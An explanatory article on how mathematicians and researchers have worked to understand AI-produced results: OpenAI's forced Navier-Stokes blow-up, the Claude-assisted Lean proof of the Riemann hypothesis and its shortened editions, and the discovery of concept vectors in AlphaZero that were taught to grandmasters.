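Here *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* an outside force, such as stirring. The fluid is incompressible. The second term on the left appears because moving fluid carries its own velocity along with it. This term multiplies *u* by itself, which makes the equations hard. As Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains, Jean Leray showed in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody could show that it stays smooth forever.

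A blow-up is unsurprising when the outside force driving it also becomes infinite. Anyone can write down a flow that becomes infinite at *t* = 1, work out the other terms in the equation, and call whatever is left over the force, but the force then usually becomes infinite too. For example, suppose a quantity *y* obeys *y*′ = −*y* + *f*, so that it decays without the force *f*. To make *y* equal 1/(1 − *t*), the force has to be 1/(1 − *t*)² + 1/(1 − *t*), which is 110 at *t* = 0.9, 10,100 at *t* = 0.99, and infinite at *t* = 1.

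OpenAI's theorem excludes this. According to *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), the theorem is that for every positive viscosity there is a force that is smooth at all times, including *t* = 1, and zero outside a bounded region of space and time. The resulting flow is smooth before *t* = 1, stays within a fixed region and has bounded energy, yet it blows up. Many people had hoped for an answer about a fluid with no outside force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) describes the proof as eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

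The first readable version of part of the proof appeared the same month. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote OpenAI's construction of the main flow and claimed no original mathematics. The flow swirls around an axis and keeps nearly the same shape while it shrinks and speeds up towards *t* = 1. It doesn't satisfy the equations exactly, and the error has two parts. One is a small remainder that fades faster than any power of 1 − *t*, as e^(−1/(1 − *t*)) does, so it can go into the smooth force. The other part comes from a stress, an internal push between neighbouring parts of the fluid. It need not be small, and something else has to cancel it.

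Fine ripples can cancel the stress. A ripple of the form 3 cos(*Nx*) averages to zero over a wavelength, but its square averages to 4.5, whether *N* is 10 or 10,000. Because the equations multiply velocity by itself, ripples too fine to matter individually still exert a steady push on the large flow, which cancels the stress if it has the right strength and direction.

The obstacle is friction, which damps a ripple at a rate proportional to *N*², so very fine ripples die out almost at once. An outside force could keep them going, but it would have to oscillate faster and faster as *t* approached 1, and then it wouldn't be smooth. The ripples therefore have to get their energy from the main flow. OpenAI's agents chose an unstable flow that generates and amplifies the ripples itself. In late October, about seven weeks after the manuscript came out, Scott Armstrong, a mathematician who works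 on equations of this kind, reported that specialists had understood this idea.

In a textbook example, ripples gain energy from the flow of a river. The river moves faster towards the surface, and fine ripples in it lean upstream. The faster water above drags their tops forward, which turns them upright and widens the spacing between them. If friction is negligible, each ripple keeps its rate of spin, so its speed is proportional to the spacing. When the spacing grows tenfold, the speed also grows tenfold, and the push on the river, which depends on the square of the speed, grows a hundredfold. The ripples then tip over downstream and weaken.

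*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), on the ripples, or "oscillatory pulses", cites two papers on exact wave solutions in flows of this kind. OpenAI's pulses probably work in a related way. The ripples can't supply every stress, since an average of squares is never negative. This is probably why Lei and Ren have to show that the stress and the shear of the main flow (how its speed changes with distance from the axis) satisfy an "admissible cone condition".

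Part II, which contains the proof's surprising idea, took longest to rewrite and came out only in November. Lei and Ren also added a simplified linear model of their own that explains the core of the vortex more clearly. Their work also lets specialists examine the steps of the prose proof, which matters because Lean had certified a slightly different argument.

### Building on the blow-up

Other mathematicians used the theorem within weeks, and some needed almost none of this explanation. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, use OpenAI's flow as is. They take any smooth flow, make it vanish in a small region, and put a shrunken copy of OpenAI's flow there. The two flows never overlap, so they don't affect each other, and the combined flow blows up.

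In their main theorem, scaling determines how small the extra force can be. A copy that is λ times smaller moves λ times faster, finishes λ² times sooner, and needs a force λ³ times stronger. A force's size is usually measured by the square root of its total squared strength over space. The copy's volume is λ³ times smaller, so this measure grows only by a factor of λ³/λ^(3/2) = λ^(3/2). Adding it up over the shorter time divides it by λ², so the total scales as λ^(−1/2) and approaches zero as the copies get smaller.

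A stricter measure also counts *s* derivatives of the force, where *s* can be a fraction. Each derivative contributes a factor of λ, so the total becomes λ^(*s* − 1/2), which shrinks only if *s* < 1/2. This matches the theorem that, for a fluid starting at rest, forces that cause a blow-up lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force exactly when *s* < 1/2. Someone could work this out without knowing how the vortex feeds its ripples, so it is no evidence that anyone has understood the proof.

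The paper on the IPM equation, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand, comes closer to reusing an idea. It proposes a blow-up with no outside force, modeled on a recent manuscript about the unforced Euler equations. That manuscript builds a solution by repeatedly adding localized oscillations and corrections to earlier solutions.

*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions* applies the third of the five tests of understanding, which is to find where the idea stops working. It lists properties of OpenAI's flow. According to its theorem, any flow with those properties stays smooth if the force is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. OpenAI's force is zero throughout some region but not everywhere, so it is not analytic, because an analytic function that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. A force that is zero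 everywhere is analytic, so if the theorem holds, a blow-up with no outside force would have to differ from OpenAI's in at least one of the listed properties.

On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their own solution. Understanding AI calls it stronger than OpenAI's but doesn't explain how. Their September drafts had covered only the related equations, so the new result at least extends their method to the problem OpenAI had solved. Mathematicians would most like to see a blow-up with no force at all, but "stronger" could also mean a smaller improvement, such as a more restricted kind of force. The same day's news about the Riemann hypothesis overshadowed the announcement.

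### What Alpöge understood when he released the Riemann proof

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of the work to October 6. The breakthrough came on November 15, and Alpöge and Claude had the generalized version a day later. Alpöge therefore had less than a week to study the complete argument before he published it.

His note says that he chose the direction and acknowledges that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In a footnote, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes, he says he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his account of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". So the first explanation of the proof was partly an AI's work, and the person who published it wasn't sure it was right.

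The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that many news reports repeated. On November 23 Alpöge said he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He apologized and acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

### The argument in outline

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about counting primes. Number theorists often count them with weights, so that every power of a prime *p* up to *X* contributes log *p*. The total is called the von Mangoldt sum of length *X*. The prime powers up to 10 are 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7, so the sum of length 10 is 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.8. For large *X* the sum is close to *X*, and the hypothesis holds exactly when the two differ by at most a constant times √*X* (log *X*)².

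Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov in a simpler setting, function fields, where the corresponding question is how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system with *q* elements. Stepanov constructed a nonzero polynomial that is zero at every solution. A nonzero polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros. If it has a triple zero at every solution, each solution accounts for three of the 12, so there are at most four solutions. Zeros of higher multiplicity give a better bound, as long as the degree doesn't grow too fast.

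Up to constants, a multiplicity of *m* leaves an error of about *q*/*m* + *m* in the count. With *q* = 10,000, both *m* = 10 and *m* = 1,000 give 1,010. The best choice is *m* = 100, the square root of *q*, which gives 200. In this setting, the Riemann hypothesis requires an error of at most about √*q*.

To give a polynomial a triple zero at a point, one requires the polynomial and its first two derivatives to vanish there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, and this had blocked the method. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of the substitute, a chain of theta lifts. These are operations that turn one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another on a different space. Each lift does the job of one unit of multiplicity. Alpöge had led Claude to this idea from a toy problem, and Claude then suggested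 using √*X* lifts for a von Mangoldt sum of length *X*, or a thousand lifts in a row for the primes up to a million.

Alpöge expected this line to astonish his colleagues, but he added, "what else could it be?" Replacing *q* with *X* in Stepanov's arithmetic gives the same answer, so someone who knows the 1969 proof can predict the length of the chain. The next questions are why a theta lift behaves like a unit of multiplicity and why the end product of the chain isn't zero. Stepanov's method also has to show that its polynomial isn't zero, because the zero polynomial vanishes everywhere and so puts no limit on the number of solutions.

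A reader could test any fuller account by applying it to function fields, where the chain of lifts should reduce to ordinary multiplicity or to something that plays the same role. If it doesn't, either the account is wrong or the comparison with Stepanov is looser than Alpöge's note suggests.

### Why deletion failed and rewriting worked

Volunteers started a project called rh-trim to check, map and shrink the archive. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, their map showed that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest builds the theories the argument relies on, and much of it is established mathematics that Mathlib had never included.

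The volunteers then used a tool to delete everything that the final theorems didn't depend on. This removed at most about 8 percent of the archive, and the trimmed version never compiled. Such a tool can't remove a detour that the proof still uses. For example, if one file turns a sum into an integral and another, thousands of files later, turns the integral back into the same sum, the tool would keep both because the proof depends on them.

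Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, took a different approach with several colleagues and Claude. He said he unrolled the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then rolled it up again. A flat proof puts the sum, the integral and the second sum next to each other, so the detour is visible. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. For instance, the new editions omit material connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about number systems built from roots of unity.

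On November 25, five days after Alpöge's release, the group published two editions. The compact edition aims for the fewest lines, while the readable one has a clearer structure, commentary and navigation guides. The compact edition's 76,000 lines exclude comments and blank lines, but the original's 17.4 million include them, so the many headlines comparing these figures mixed two ways of counting. The table lists the two kinds of count separately. heise online's *Riemann hypothesis* also gives the totals for the new editions.

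| Edition | Files | Code only | All lines, including comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | about 15 million | about 17.4 million |
| Readable | 801 | about 300,000 | about 477,000 |
| Compact | 792 | about 76,000 | about 113,000 |

The compact edition is about 200 times smaller than the original in code and 150 times smaller in total. The shrinking tool that Lu and colleagues built cut research projects by little more than 20 percent, so a reduction this large suggests that the original was very wasteful. The reduction also extended well beyond the supporting theories. If the volunteers' 6.6 percent refers to lines, the final argument alone took about a million lines in the original, more than ten times as many as the whole compact edition.

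The compact edition may not be the shortest possible either. One user told Sernau that they had completed about 70 percent of the proof in 35,000 lines, using a single GPT-6.2 Sol agent on a $100 ChatGPT plan. At that rate, the finished proof would have been about 50,000 lines long. But Anthropic published first, and nobody can check an unfinished proof as a whole.

The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The compact edition takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, provided Mathlib is already prepared. Several independent checkers accepted it. Its licence lets anyone copy and modify it, whereas Alpöge's archive came without a licence. For people who want to take the proof apart, these practical changes may matter as much as the line count.

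### Maps, drafts and who has read them

A dependency map shows which results in a proof rely on which others. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, made an atlas of the Riemann proof. He has also built web pages for other machine-checked proofs (Naskręcki, 2026), where a reader can trace every dependency, inspect each tactic, and switch between the exact formulas and a more readable notation without installing Lean.

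A map helps a reader decide where to start, since a lemma that hundreds of others depend on deserves attention first. But it can't give the reasons behind the proof's steps. A map of EQP's proof, for instance, wouldn't explain the equation with eleven negations.

The commentary in the readable edition of the Riemann proof is meant to supply the reasons. Claude wrote all of this commentary and all the Lean code in both editions, with direction and advice from Sernau and his colleagues. According to the project's documentation, only machines have checked the proof, no mathematician has read it all the way through, and no paper accompanies it. At 50 lines a page, the readable edition's 477,000 lines would fill about 9,500 pages.

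ITHome suggests that the compact edition corresponds to a human-readable argument of under 1,300 pages. It gets this figure by applying the ratio of 250,000 pages to 14.7 million lines, so the estimate rests on Alpöge's joke.

Michael Rubinstein's account is better evidence of how long an explanation might be. He wrote it with help from Claude, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Gemini. The second version, dated November 22, has 265 pages and lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. It was written before Sernau's group released its editions, so a later version could draw on much cleaner code.

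| Account | Who wrote it | State |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's four-page note | Alpöge, who relied on a machine-written summary for the parts Claude had worked out | An outline, parts of which Alpöge himself doubts |
| Commentary in the readable edition | Claude, under the direction of Sernau and colleagues | Accompanies a complete formal proof; no mathematician had read it all at its release |
| Rubinstein's account | Rubinstein, with Claude, Codex and Gemini | 265 pages, with several proofs missing |

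News reports that someone has "checked" the proof do not necessarily mean that the person read it. Techno-Science reports that Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition on November 26, a day after its release. He had run software tools on it, which is good evidence that the code is valid but not that he had read the 76,000 lines.

Lean ignores comments, so Claude's commentary could describe a step wrongly and every checker would still accept the code. The human-written outline of the Robbins proof in Isabelle contained such a mistake, in a far smaller file. In this case Claude wrote both the code and the commentary, and perhaps nobody knows the argument well enough to notice a plausible mistake. Alpöge's summary carries the same risk, as he admits in a footnote. Rubinstein's account is safer in one respect, because a reader can see where the proofs are missing.

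An expert could test the commentary without reading it all. She could pick several lemmas at random from the middle of the proof, read only what the commentary says about each, and try to prove them herself. If she succeeds, the commentary probably explains the mathematics, but if she repeatedly has to open the code, it explains little.

In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported Maynard's view that no human yet fully understood the proof. Maynard was "super excited" that the problem had been solved but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from an AI. In the March interview that Understanding AI quotes, Tao said mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two existing areas. The chain of theta lifts may be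 such a connection, but number theorists can't say how general it is until somebody can explain why it works.

Comparing a new proof with a known one helped with Erdős problem 728, but the Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof to compare with. A possible second proof is a 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI assistance. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced it within hours of Alpöge's release. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, mathematicians will have an argument whose author can answer questions about it.

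### Using the theorem and extending the method

Mathematicians can use the proof's conclusion without understanding the proof. Number theorists had already proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized version. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (November 2026) studies how far the count of an L-function's zeros strays from its expected value. Where it would normally cite a theorem in a journal, it cites a file in Alpöge's Lean code, giving the names of three theorems and the exact version. It also cites Sutherland's verification files.

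Extending the method is a harder test. *Гипотеза Римана* reports that, nine days after Alpöge's release, the start-up Axiom Math announced formal proofs of seven theorems that extend his result to Dedekind zeta functions. These functions do for larger number systems what the zeta function does for whole numbers. If the whole numbers are extended to include √2, for example, 7 is no longer prime, because 7 = (3 + √2)(3 − √2).

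Axiom's claim covers two infinite families of such systems. Totally real systems come from equations whose roots are all real, and CM fields extend a totally real system by the square root of a suitable negative number. The system with √2 is totally real, but Alpöge's proof already settles it, since its zeta function is the ordinary one multiplied by a Dirichlet L-function. A root of *x*³ − 4*x* − 1 = 0 would give a new case, because all three roots are real but the zeta function doesn't break up into Dirichlet L-functions. The claim would not settle the extended hypothesis in full, because some systems are in neither family. One example comes from *x*³ = 2, which has one real root and two that are not real.

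Axiom published a 73-page paper along with about 1.33 million lines of Lean. If the claim holds up, the method isn't tied to the functions Alpöge started with, and he was right to expect it to extend further. The extension is weaker evidence of human understanding, because Axiom develops AI systems that find and formalize proofs, and a machine may have transferred the method, as with the Erdős problems that followed number 728.

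The code also takes three published theorems as axioms, so it isn't complete in the way Alpöge's is. Someone still has to compare Axiom's formal versions with the original papers, because if one is slightly stronger than the theorem proved in the paper, everything that depends on it could be worthless. Neither this comparison nor peer review had taken place when the company made its announcement.

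## Finding new chess concepts inside AlphaZero

The people who rewrote the Robbins proof and shortened the Riemann proof had steps to start from, and a proof checker could confirm that each new version still proved its theorem. An AlphaZero game has no such steps. The continuations in its search tree show the moves it predicts, but not why it rates one final position above another.

Researchers can examine the activations of AlphaZero's network, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The network starts from 7,616 numbers that encode the board, the preceding positions and details such as castling rights. It passes them through a stack of 19 main layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, or 256 for every square. It then splits into two branches, one for the move probabilities and one for the estimate of the outcome. A concept vector is a direction in these activations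 that represents one idea. To get anything useful from it, researchers have to find the direction and then work out what it means in chess.

### Looking for ideas people already had

The earlier work, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), looked for many concepts that people had already named. The researchers took 100,000 games from ChessBase, an archive of games, and scored the positions for each concept. Some concepts, such as king safety, came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For others, they wrote short programs, such as one that checks whether the player to move still has both bishops. For each concept and each layer of AlphaZero's network, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the layer's activations, to predict the concept's score. Accurate predictions on positions the probe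 was not fitted to show that the layer represents the concept in a simple form.

Many of the probes worked, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. McGrath and colleagues also probed copies of the network saved during training, and found that many concepts were hard to detect until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then appeared quickly. In 12 positions, the probe meant to predict Stockfish's total score gave White a far higher score than Stockfish did, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula scores the board as it stands, but the network had apparently already allowed for the capture.

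A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already programmed. It also shows only a correlation, so the network might represent a concept without using it to choose moves. An earlier version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), ends with the question of whether researchers could go beyond human knowledge and learn something new.

### A method that needs no labels

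Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took up that question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). A longer preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives many of the details. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" makes whoever acquires it better at some task and "unit" means that it contains nothing superfluous.

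Suppose first that people have sorted some positions by hand into those that contain a concept and those that don't. Write *z*⁺ for the activations of a position with the concept, *z*⁻ for those of a position without it, and *v* for the vector to be found. The score of a position is *v* · *z*, which means multiplying each activation by the matching entry of *v* and adding up the results. The problem is then to

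minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ for every such pair.

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*. Keeping it small tends to make most entries exactly zero, so the vector uses few activations, which is how the method enforces "nothing superfluous". The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

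New concepts have no labels, so Schut and colleagues get their comparisons from the tree search. From any position, the search selects one line of play and rejects many others. The researchers assume that some concept explains the choice, and that it is stronger in the chosen line than in the rejected one at every move. The constraint becomes *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at each depth *t* of the line, which is 5 or 10 moves long. If the plan was to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

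Sometimes there is no real reason for AlphaZero's choice between two lines, because they are about equally good. The preprint therefore uses a rejected line only if it was clearly worse, meaning that its estimated value was at least 0.2 lower, it received a noticeably smaller share of the search's visits, or both.

### A case with three activations

Imagine a network with only three activations. Here are their values after each of the first two moves of a chosen line and a rejected one:

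| Depth | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | (3, 2, 4) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Move 2 | (2, 4, 3) | (3, 3, 3) | (−1, 1, 0) |

A vector of zeros satisfies all the constraints as printed, because it gives every position a score of 0, and it is the smallest possible vector. Any working version has to exclude it. This example does so by adding the requirement that the chosen line score at least 1 more than the rejected line at each move.

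For move 1 alone, the smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0, 0). The first activation differs by 2 between the two lines, so a weight of 0.5 on it gives exactly the required margin. At move 2, however, the same vector gives a margin of −0.5, which puts the rejected line ahead. The smallest vector that works for both moves is (0, 1, 0). It gives the chosen line scores of 2 at move 1 and 4 at move 2, and the rejected line scores of 1 and 3. The vector (0.1, 1.1, 0) also satisfies both conditions, but its entries add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so it is not the minimum.

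The first activation looked like the explanation at move 1, but move 2 showed that this was a coincidence. The real problem has 16,384 activations instead of three and only a few dozen comparisons, so coincidences are much more likely. Schut and colleagues reduce them by adding rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line one or more moves later.

### Trying it on known concepts

Before looking for anything new, Schut and colleagues checked whether the method could recover ideas that people already had. They found vectors from part of the data and counted how often the inequalities held on the rest. The preprint gives these averages for layer 19, the last layer before the network splits:

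| Known concepts | Inequalities that hold on new data |
|---|---|
| Presence of a particular piece, such as a queen | 99% |
| Strategic themes from a set of training puzzles, such as knight outposts | 92% |
| Components of Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety | 76% |
| Type of opening | 100% |

A randomly chosen vector would satisfy about half of the inequalities, so 76 percent is only a moderate success. Results for individual Stockfish components ranged from 0 to 100 percent. But the method needed little data, and about ten examples were often enough for the presence of a piece.

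They also tested whether the vectors influence play, which the earlier probes could not show. They took the activations for a puzzle, shifted them slightly along the concept vector, and ran the rest of the network. In the toy case, this would mean slightly raising the second activation. The shift could make the network solve more puzzles on the vector's theme, and the vectors that had done best on new data helped most.

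### Where to look for something new

Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a range of openings. They compared the final version with an earlier one rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, and kept only the 3,974 positions where the two versions preferred different moves. These disagreements reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training, when it was already very strong.

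They chose the layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. For instance, the lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. At layer 19 the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. At layer 23, in the branch that chooses moves, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The encoded boards had almost the same rank, 728 and 730, so the extra variety arises inside the network.

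Schut and colleagues treat these gaps of about 5 and 3 percent as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The gaps are a reasonable guide to where to search, but weak evidence that the concepts are there. Rank measures variety, and unusual positions can add variety whether or not the play in them is good.

### Can a weaker copy learn it?

The optimization produces a vector for any position, but some vectors fit only that one position. So the next step is to check whether a vector captures something a learner could use in other positions.

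For each vector, Schut and colleagues look for prototype positions, where the idea should be strongly present. They run the tree search on other positions from AlphaZero's games and keep those where the chosen line scores higher than a rejected one at every move. They then randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets.

The student has to play decent chess without having learned the concept, so it is the latest saved version of AlphaZero whose top move matches the final version's on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its move probabilities on the training positions closer to the teacher's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. If the teacher gives one move 80 percent and another 20, and the student does the reverse, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8),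 or about 0.83. It falls to about 0.09 when the student gives the first move 60 percent and the second 40. After training, the student is tested on how often it chooses the same move as the teacher in prototypes it has not seen.

A weaker player improves after almost any lessons from a stronger one, so as a control, a second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less than the student trained on a concept's prototypes. In the examples that Schut and colleagues plot, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that self-play took between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach. According to the preprint, students trained on a concept's prototypes also got better at random positions, though by less.

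This stage removed 97.6 percent of the vectors. Both versions of the paper attribute the loss to the rule for choosing the student, but neither gives the minimum improvement a vector had to produce, so it is hard to tell how many vectors failed because nobody could teach them and how many because no suitable student existed.

### Could human games have supplied it?

A teachable concept may still be one that every grandmaster knows. To screen out such concepts, Schut and colleagues test whether the concept vector is easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games or from human games. For each set of games, they calculate the *k* main directions in which the activations vary, find the combination of those directions closest to the concept vector, and measure the squared error that remains. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's.

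Suppose that the most important direction in human games is (1, 0, 0). The multiple of it closest to the earlier toy vector, (0, 1, 0), is zero, so the error is 1. If the most important direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the closest multiple is (0.48, 0.64, 0), and the error is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

When each set gains a second direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8) for the human games and (0, 0, 1) for AlphaZero's, the human error falls to 0.64 and AlphaZero's stays at 0.36, so the score is 0.28. A concept passes only if the score is positive for every *k* tested, so this one has not been ruled out. With all three directions, either set could rebuild any vector perfectly, so the comparison would be uninformative.

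The novelty filter removed 27.1 percent of the vectors that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The comparison probably favours AlphaZero, because the vectors came from its own games. It also measures novelty against what grandmasters have played, which leaves out ideas they know but seldom get to use.

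### What the surviving concepts look like

One concept turned up in several positions that seem to have little in common. In the first, the natural move for White is to bring a bishop to the square e3, but AlphaZero puts it on g5. Black drives it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop goes to e3, so the only difference is that Black's pawn has moved one square.

That square matters a few moves later. In one continuation from the search, White lets Black take the queen and gets a bishop and a knight for it, giving up nine points of material for six by the usual count. White has no immediate follow-up and goes on developing. With Black's pawn on h6, the black king is exposed and White stands better, but White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

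In the second position, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2, which keeps a black knight off e4 and protects a pawn. The move also prepares a strange plan in which White pushes the pawn in front of its king, gives it up, and brings the rooks across the board to attack Black's king. The preprint adds a third position, in which White moves a bishop to b3, forcing a black rook to retreat and guard a pawn, before starting play on the other side of the board.

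Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals and prevent the opponent's plans, often while improving piece placement. They concede that it isn't immediately clear what the positions share. The description would fit many strong moves. Someone who memorized it could state something like a main idea but would have little chance of predicting AlphaZero's move in a fourth position.

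A second concept, from the preprint's appendix, is easier to grasp. It concerns control of the centre and active pieces, which AlphaZero pursues in ways that chess manuals discourage. In one prototype, Black gives up a bishop for a knight to gain control of e4, and in some lines then advances the pawns on the side where its king would normally shelter. In another, White moves an already developed knight again before finishing development, and later returns a knight to its starting square, g1.

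In an example of a third concept, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn there and continue the attack, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept "roughly" as manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

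To help interpret the vectors, the researchers built a graph linking concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. It linked the first concept to two known ones, recapturing material and gaining space for White. But the graph contains 29 percent of all possible links, so a single link is weak evidence of what a concept means. As a useful check, the preprint reports that students trained on one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones.

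### Concept or calculation?

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the bishop move to g5 shows a new concept. Strong players already know that one can provoke a weakening pawn move. They may miss the move here because the queen sacrifice lies several moves deep and depends on a single pawn. On this view, AlphaZero's advantage is better calculation, not a concept that the players lack.

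The teachability filter gives a partial answer. The student and the teacher both choose their test moves from the network alone, without tree search. If the student improves on unseen prototypes, it has learned to recognize something in the position without calculating. This result may not carry over to people. A person may need the calculation to see the point, and a network can learn thousands of small regularities that nobody could hold in mind as one idea.

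### What the search can miss or mix up

A vector can express only concepts that a weighted sum can detect, which rules out some familiar ones, such as opposite-coloured bishops, where each side has one bishop and the two move on squares of different colours. Suppose one activation is 1 if White's bishop is on the light squares and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for Black's. The concept is present at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and absent at (0, 0) and (1, 1). For a vector (*a*, *b*) to represent it, (1, 0) must score at least as high as (1, 1), so *a* ≥ *a* + *b*, and *b* can't be positive. The position (0, 1) must also score at least as high as (0, 0), so *b* can't be negative. So *b* is 0, and by the same argument so is *a*, which leaves only the zero vector, and that gives every position the same score.

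The difficulty disappears if some layer has already computed a separate activation for "exactly one of the two", and networks often compute combinations like this. Otherwise, the method finds nothing or a poor substitute. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they recovered only a subset of AlphaZero's concepts.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the accuracy for many concepts levelled off in AlphaZero's later layers, so the two networks may organize their knowledge differently.

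Lomasov and colleagues interpret the drop as a drift towards alien representations, which would make deep layers a sensible place to look for new ideas. It could also mean that the human concepts remain in a form their detectors miss. They looked for known concepts, so their study doesn't repeat the search for new ones.

One vector can also blend two ideas. A third comparison in the toy case might have (4, 2, 5) for the chosen line and (2, 3, 3) for the rejected one. The difference is (2, −1, 2), so the old answer (0, 1, 0) fails and the smallest vector that works is (0, 1, 1). Perhaps AlphaZero chose the first line to gain space and this one to save a piece, in which case the vector mixes two unrelated reasons. The calculation would not reveal this, and a blend could pass both filters, since a student can learn two ideas from one set of examples. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* acknowledges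 that a plan may involve several concepts, but its method looks for only one.

Some prototypes contain no lesson. The preprint shows a drawn endgame in which AlphaZero moves a rook to d1, although other moves were just as good. Schut and colleagues deliberately allowed such cases when they selected puzzles for people. They didn't require the best move to be much better than the alternatives, partly because AlphaZero's estimates are noisy and because such a requirement would have left mostly short tactical puzzles.

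AlphaZero can also be wrong. For the puzzles, Schut and colleagues discarded positions where its estimate disagreed with the results of further games it played against itself, or changed abruptly along the line. This catches some mistakes, but it would not have caught the weakness that the ring attack exposed in KataGo, because both sides share it in self-play.

Other researchers can't rerun the search for concepts on AlphaZero, because its code and games are proprietary. They can inspect the prototypes that Schut and colleagues published from the human experiment, and they could try the method on Lc0, an open-source engine based on the same design.

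The weakest step is describing a concept vector in words. When Dahn named an expression in the Robbins proof, the name had an exact definition, and anyone could replace it with the original symbols. The concept vectors have exact definitions too, but only as lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions after looking at the prototypes, and the method does not check them. One could test a description by asking strong players to use it to separate new prototypes from ordinary positions. To teach the concepts, Schut and colleagues gave four grandmasters the positions and AlphaZero's continuations, with no labels or descriptions.

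## Teaching grandmasters and testing what people have learned

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. They learned much as chess students usually do, by solving puzzles on a theme and then studying the solutions, but nobody told them the themes.

### Three rounds of puzzles

In the first round, each player looked for the best move in four positions for each concept. In the second, the player saw the same positions with the continuations that AlphaZero's search had chosen. In the third, the player got new positions for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the positions between the first and third rounds. They expected each puzzle to take a long time, so three of the players got only three concepts and the fourth got four. No concept went to more than one player.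 Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a figure that seems to count the repeated positions twice.

The study doesn't reveal which player earned which scores.

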